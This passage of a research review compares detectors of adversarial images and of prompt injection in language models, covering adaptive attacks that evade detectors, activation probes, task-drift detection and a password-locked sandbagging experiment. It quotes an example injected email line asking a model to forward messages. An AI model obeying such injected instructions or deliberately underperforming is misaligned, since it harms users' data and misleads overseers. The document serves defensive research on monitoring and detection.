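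The two papers measure success differently. Yun and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the classifier still labels the image correctly or the detector flags it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far look only at images that fooled the classifier and report the share that the detector caught. All results are for a 5% false-positive rate.

| System | Attack | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and logit tests, CIFAR-10 | Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Attack failed on 33.7% of images |
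| Recovery and logit tests, CIFAR-10 | PGD aimed at the classifier and the fused score | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Attack failed on 20.7% to 23.4% |
| The same tests with an adversarially trained classifier | PGD aimed at the classifier and the fused score | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Attack failed on 93.3% to 93.6% |
| Verifier, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 | Three attacks aimed at both networks | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Detector caught 39% to 47% |
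| Verifier, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at both networks | $L_2$, 3.0 | Detector caught 2% to 3% |
| Verifier, on STL-10 | Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at both networks | $L_2$, 3.0 | Detector caught 62% |

The detectors' own designers reported all of these figures. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' adaptive tests, so it is safest to read the figures as upper limits until outsiders have tried to break the detectors. Yun and colleagues list stronger detector-aware attacks and repeated restarts as future work.

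#### Recovery and logit tests

Adaptive attacks remove most of the protection that these tests give against ordinary PGD, but Yun and colleagues found that the detector still makes the attack harder. In 99.8% of the 1,000 attacked images they examined, the direction that best fooled the classifier partly opposed the direction that best lowered the recovery score. An attacker therefore has to balance the two goals, but the attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of images.

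The result with the adversarially trained classifier looks far better, but adversarial training alone makes many attacks fail, so the result doesn't show how much the detector contributed. It also counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. If the classifier's clean accuracy were 85%, for example, the attack would fail on about 79% of all images. Subtracting up to 5 points for clean images that the detector rejects leaves at least 74%. That figure is plausible by Tramèr's check, unlike the 88% above.

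#### Signature-guided training

The verifier held up best among the detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked. A simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores correlations between activations, caught at most 1.4% of attacks aimed at it. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so it almost always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Flagging unusually low scores wouldn't solve this, because the attacker could aim for a typical score instead.

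The verifier's robustness came from training on adaptive attacks, not from the signatures. Removing the signatures slightly raised its AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10, from 0.79 to 0.83, though it lowered accuracy on clean images. In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive-attack training reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01. The verifier learns to give attacked images their original labels, so it is essentially an adversarially trained classifier used to check an ordinary one. Its robust detection therefore comes from robust classification, which fits Tramèr's argument.

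The poor $L_2$ results are partly due to the budget of 3.0, which is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. It is also well above 1.74, the largest $L_2$ norm possible on these images under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so the verifier faced larger changes than in training. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 5.2. A budget of 3.0 would then be smaller than the changes used in training, which may explain why the verifier did much better on STL-10.

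However, all the attacks on the verifier were targeted, so each had to reach one particular wrong class. An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to reach without detection, so detection rates could be lower in practice.

### Where a detector still helps

A detector can force the attacker to make larger changes to an image. Carlini and Wagner measured a fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 that still left the changes invisible, but on handwritten digits the two most effective detectors forced changes that people would almost notice. Making the attack slower protects much less. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial image takes ten seconds instead of one.

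A detector also leaves the classifier unchanged. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training, one of the few defences to survive adaptive testing, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. An operator who can't accept the lower accuracy may still want a detector to stop attackers who use standard tools and don't know about it.

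Attackers who can't see inside the model are easier to resist. Yun and colleagues tested an attack that could only send images to the classifier and read its output, up to 1,000 times per image. Robust accuracy was 5.5% without the detector and 97.6% with it. But the attack did not try to evade the detector. In a real service, the attacker would see which images the detector rejected and could learn from that.

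Attackers who rely on queries usually have to send many nearly identical images. A stateful detector stores recent queries and looks for such a series by measuring how close queries are to each other, rather than how far each one is from clean data. *AdvQDet* (2024) tested a stateful detector against six query attacks that adapt their steps to avoid detection. The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time without a defence and never with the detector, which caught them after about three queries. The same attacks got past two earlier stateful detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, 37% to 100% of the time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack could beat its detector only by adding substantial noise to the image.

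Stateful detection works only if the attacker has to experiment on the live system. An attacker who trains a similar model can experiment on that instead and send only the finished image, which leaves no series of queries to detect.

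## Do these measurements work for language models?

Researchers can record and compare a language model's hidden activations much as they do an image classifier's. Detectors built on these comparisons often separate clean from malicious prompts almost perfectly in tests, but the cause of the separation is harder to identify because changing a text usually changes its length, subject and style at once.

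The main attack in this work is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a user asks a language model to process, such as a web page or an email. For example, an email that the user wants summarised might contain the line "Forward the last ten messages to this address". The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction.

### Why clean and modified prompts don't line up

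A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. If an attacker inserts ten tokens after the 50th token of a 200-token email, the altered email has 210 tokens. Token 100 of the altered email corresponds to token 90 of the original, and the ten new tokens have no counterpart there.

Text also has no natural equivalent of the pixel budget. Changing a picture's pixels by up to 8/255 leaves its label the same, but changing one letter turns "do not pay" into "do now pay". An injected instruction is meant to add new meaning, and anyone can see it in the text. A large shift in the internal representations is therefore much less surprising than it is for an invisible change to a photograph.

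### Turning a prompt into one vector

To compare prompts of different lengths, researchers usually reduce each one to a single vector per layer. Many take the representation of the last token, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Others average over all the tokens, or take the largest value of each activation across the tokens.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. If an injection shifts ten tokens of a 1,000-token document by 5 in the same direction and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by only 0.05. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a maximum to catch harmful content in a small part of a long text.

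Whether the average over tokens or the last token works better depends on the task. In tests of Qwen2.5-14B, *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports 85.4% accuracy on a banking task with the average and 34.5% with the last token. For predicting the next token, the last token gave 91.0% and the average 53.9%. A classifier also has to be used on the same kind of vector it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to last tokens worked less well when it was used to score every token and the maximum was taken.

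Last-token scores are sensitive to small changes near the end of the prompt. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that an ordinary typing error rotated the representation of its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and that the effect fell below 15% of that size within about ten tokens. But replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the last-token representation in Llama 3.1 8B by 26.4 degrees, or 76% of the average angle between two unrelated prompts.

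Such errors also weaken detectors. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on last-token activations to recognise malicious prompts. About three small typing errors per message, mostly near the end, reduced the share it caught from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens, detection fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The original probe's detection rate fell by 0.6 points when a short fixed text was added after the message and the probe read the last token of that text instead.

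A third approach compares the activations before and after the model reads the untrusted passage. If $x_{\text{pri}}$ is the user's request alone and $x$ is the request followed by the passage, the activation delta at layer $k$ is

$$\Delta_k(x)=\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_{\text{pri}}),$$

with both representations taken at the last token. An operator can calculate this in a working system, because it needs the user's request but no clean copy of the passage.

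The delta differs from a paired deviation because even a clean passage changes the activations. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) for the request alone, (4, 0) with a clean passage, and (4, 3) with an injected passage. The two deltas have lengths 4 and 5, while the paired deviation between the clean and injected cases has length 3. A detector has to learn which part of the delta a clean passage would also cause.

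### When a few dimensions dominate

Cosine distance can be misleading in transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how a handful of activations can be hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and barely change between inputs. These can keep the cosine distance small even when the other activations change a lot. Their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

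Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few activations could dominate cosine similarity in four older transformers. In two layers of XLNet, a single activation contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In one layer of BERT, the similarities calculated without the most dominant activation explained only about 5% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant activations were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions, so cosine distance could mostly reflect differences that matter little to the output.

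For example, four clean prompts might have the representations (150, 1, 1), (150, −1, −1), (50, 1, −1) and (50, −1, 1). An attack moves the first prompt's representation to (150, −1, −1), the same as the second prompt's. The cosine distance between the first prompt's original and new representations is only 0.0002, because the first activation is so much larger than the others.

Dividing by the average distance between clean prompts doesn't fully solve this, because the large activation also varies a lot. Standardisation corrects each activation separately:

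$$z_i=\frac{\phi_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the activation's mean and standard deviation over the clean prompts. Here the means are 100, 0 and 0, and the standard deviations are 50, 1 and 1. The attack then moves the prompt from (1, 1, 1) to (1, −1, −1).

| Measure | Raw activations | Standardised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.0002 | 1.33 |
| Cosine distance, divided by the clean average | 0.30 | 1.00 |
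| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Euclidean distance, divided by the clean average | 0.04 | 1.00 |

After standardisation, both normalised scores correctly show that the attack moved the prompt as far as replacing it with another one would.

Standardisation changes some results more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings with and without standardisation. For Llama 2, the rank correlation was at least 0.92 for three sets of sentences but only 0.65 for a fourth. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) uses another correction for Gemma 3 models, setting the largest activations to zero before calculating cosine similarity. Either correction should be applied only to the measurement, because removing massive activations from the model itself can make it perform worse.

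A few very large activations can make an average over tokens depend on the length of the prompt. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these large values tend to occur at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. If the first token has an activation of 8,000 and the others are near zero, the average is about 80 for a 100-token prompt and 40 for a 200-token prompt. It therefore makes sense to leave the first token out of the average.

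### Detecting task drift

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used activation deltas to detect "task drift", in which text from an outside source causes a model to deviate from the user's request. They put each prompt into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and recorded the last token's activations before the model answered. A logistic regression then classified the deltas as clean or injected.

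They trained it on 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an injected task, such as a trivia question. The training data contained no malicious instructions or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The test data contained both, along with coding tasks. The table gives AUROCs at five layers.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
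| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.616 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.996 |

In Llama 3 70B, the AUROC reached 0.994 at layer 15 but fell to 0.933 by layer 79, so the last layer doesn't always give the best detection. On a harder private test set with long documents, several languages and code, the Phi-3 14B detector had an AUROC of 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised this to 0.989.

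Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for these results. To check whether the detector was only responding to a change of topic, they injected a second question about the same passage. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.999 at three of the five layers they tested in Phi-3 3.8B. They then added similar questions to the clean passages as ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" The AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The signal at layer 7 seems to come largely from the presence of a question, while the signal at layer 23 also distinguishes a question in the text from a request to the model.

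Harmless instructions caused more problems. A second version of the detector uses a small trained network to compute a distance from the model's activations before and after it processes the text. In Mixtral 8x7B, the distance averaged 0.55 for clean passages and 1.57 for injected ones. When the user asked for a summary of a harmless ChatGPT conversation, the distance was 1.15. It fell to 0.54 when the request strongly emphasised that the model should ignore any instructions in the conversation.

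Abdelnabi and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the score reflects which instructions the model is likely to follow. However, they found similar distances whether the models carried out, refused or ignored the injected tasks. The score therefore seems to be better evidence that an instruction is present than that the model will obey it.

### What persistent homology adds

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared the shapes of clean and poisoned sets of last-token activations. The activations came from running the task-drift test set through six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

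They also studied sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt included a password, then compared "locked" prompts, which lacked the password, with "elicited" prompts, which included it.

Persistent homology describes a cloud of points by linking any two that lie within a distance $\epsilon$, then increasing $\epsilon$. At first, every point is a separate cluster. As $\epsilon$ grows, clusters merge and some links form loops. When three points are all linked to each other, the triangle between them counts as filled, and a loop disappears once filled triangles cover its hole. The result is a barcode, which has one bar for each cluster or loop, running from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears.

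Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 start as four clusters. At $\epsilon=1$, the sides connect them into one cluster and form a loop. At $\epsilon=1.41$, the diagonals link opposite corners, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. The barcode has three cluster bars from 0 to 1, a fourth that never ends, and one loop bar from 1 to 1.41.

#### Results by layer

Fay and colleagues drew 64 random groups of 4,096 clean activations and 64 groups of poisoned ones at each of five layers. They calculated a barcode for each group and summarised it in 41 numbers. Poisoned groups generally had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer, and their clusters merged later. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. The table shows how many more loops the clean groups had, on average.

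| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 87.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 118.9 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| 16 | 154.8 | 17.9 | 48.7 |
| 24 | 154.0 | 80.1 | 116.9 |
| 32 | 166.4 | 192.5 | −136.1 |

The pattern has exceptions. In Phi-3 3.8B, the poisoned groups had more loops at the last layer, and in Llama 3 70B the difference had no consistent direction. In the sandbagging test on Mistral 7B, loops formed later for locked prompts at the first two layers tested and later for elicited prompts at the other three. This reversal weakens the claim that different attacks leave the same signature. Some of the difference between locked and elicited prompts may also come from the password, which only the elicited prompts contain.

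The most informative measurement for Mistral 7B was the average distance at which clusters merged. This largely measures how far each prompt lies from its neighbours. Much of the "compression" therefore means only that poisoned activations are more spread out.

A classifier trained on the barcode summaries perfectly separated clean from poisoned groups of 4,096 prompts at every tested layer of all six models. This accuracy does not apply to single prompts. A difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation between a feature's clean and poisoned averages is 6.4 times the standard error of an average over 4,096 prompts. The classifier's training and test groups also share many prompts, because drawing 64 groups of 4,096 from about 31,000 prompts uses each prompt about eight times.

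The source of the passages could also explain part of the difference. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues' appendix, the clean test passages come from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, while most of the injected tasks are in passages from another dataset, SQuAD. Fay and colleagues trained the barcode classifier on the test set itself, so it could have learned to tell the two datasets apart. Abdelnabi and colleagues' detector couldn't have learned this, because they trained it on clean and injected versions of the same SQuAD passages.

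#### The cosine comparison

Fay and colleagues also used a simpler test to measure how spread out the before-and-after differences were. They took samples of 5,000 differences and calculated the average cosine distance between members of the same sample. In deeper layers, the poisoned differences were usually more spread out than the clean ones, but in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, the poisoned differences were less spread out.

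For comparison, the researchers also compared two halves of the clean set, two halves of the poisoned set, and two mixed samples. The clean comparison shows how much two samples of clean prompts differ by chance, but not whether adding harmless text would spread the activations just as much. They also drew only three random samples for each comparison, which is very few for a significance test.

Fay and colleagues used the same controls for a related measure of how evenly each prompt's neighbours spread in different directions. The difference was near zero between two clean halves and between two poisoned halves, as it should be, but it was systematic between two random halves of a mixed set. They see this as support for the measure, but random halves of any set should be about the same, so it more likely indicates a fault in the control.

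### An attack, a new topic or an unusual style?

More recent work shows that a detector can have a high AUROC without responding to the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six models acting as agents that read emails, files and web pages. Using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, without any activations, they got an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, make a similar criticism of a test on a vision-language agent.

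Kale and Vishwanath then added three kinds of harmless cases that resembled the attacks. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. A harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. They compared a standard probe with one also trained on clean twins and look-alikes. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

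| Text | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probe also used a different classifier, but this classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications when trained on the standard data. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training data. However, the new probe missed many more plain-text attacks in new applications.

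A stricter threshold hides much of the problem. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal text in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the new probe caught 95%. Most of this gain came from the better classifier. At the same threshold, the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes, while the new one flagged 2%.

Probes that detect malicious prompts more generally also perform worse on unseen data. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise warns that near-perfect results on familiar datasets can be too optimistic.

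#### Presence and success

A detector may respond to injections without revealing whether they work. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models. PIShield is a probe trained to recognise injected text. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and Attention Tracker measures how far it shifts away from the user's request. The table gives AUROCs against the same harmless prompts.

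| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for PIShield to detect and for the model to reject. Attention Tracker is closer to measuring whether the injected text influences the answer. But the successful and failed attacks used different texts, so differences in wording or length may explain some of the gap.

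A model's activations can vary more with a prompt injection's style than with whether the injection succeeds. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compared direct injections with ones hidden in stories or role-play. At every layer, the distance between disguised and direct injections was larger than the distance between direct injections the model obeyed and those it resisted. At layer 1, it was eight to nine times as large. A large distance between two prompts may therefore reflect how they were written more than how the model responds to them.

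#### Controls that separate the explanations

Each control below is harmless but shares a feature with an attack. The idea for the fifth control comes from *AlignSentinel* (2026), which distinguishes instructions that fit the user's request from those that conflict with it.

| Harmless control | A high score suggests that the detector responds to |
|---|---|
| The same conversation without the injection | Position or the surrounding text |
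| An unrelated factual paragraph, as long as the injection and in the same place | Length or a change of topic |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | Formatting |
| An instruction to a human reader | Instruction-like wording |
| An instruction that fits the user's request | Any instruction to the model |
| The clean prompt with typos near the end | Small changes close to the last token |

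The unrelated paragraph tests whether a harmless change of topic, which is common in newsletters and long email threads, causes a false alarm. The task-drift experiments leave this open. Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that their detector can catch an injected question on the same topic as the passage, so it doesn't need a change of topic to detect an injection, but it might still mistake a harmless change of topic for one.
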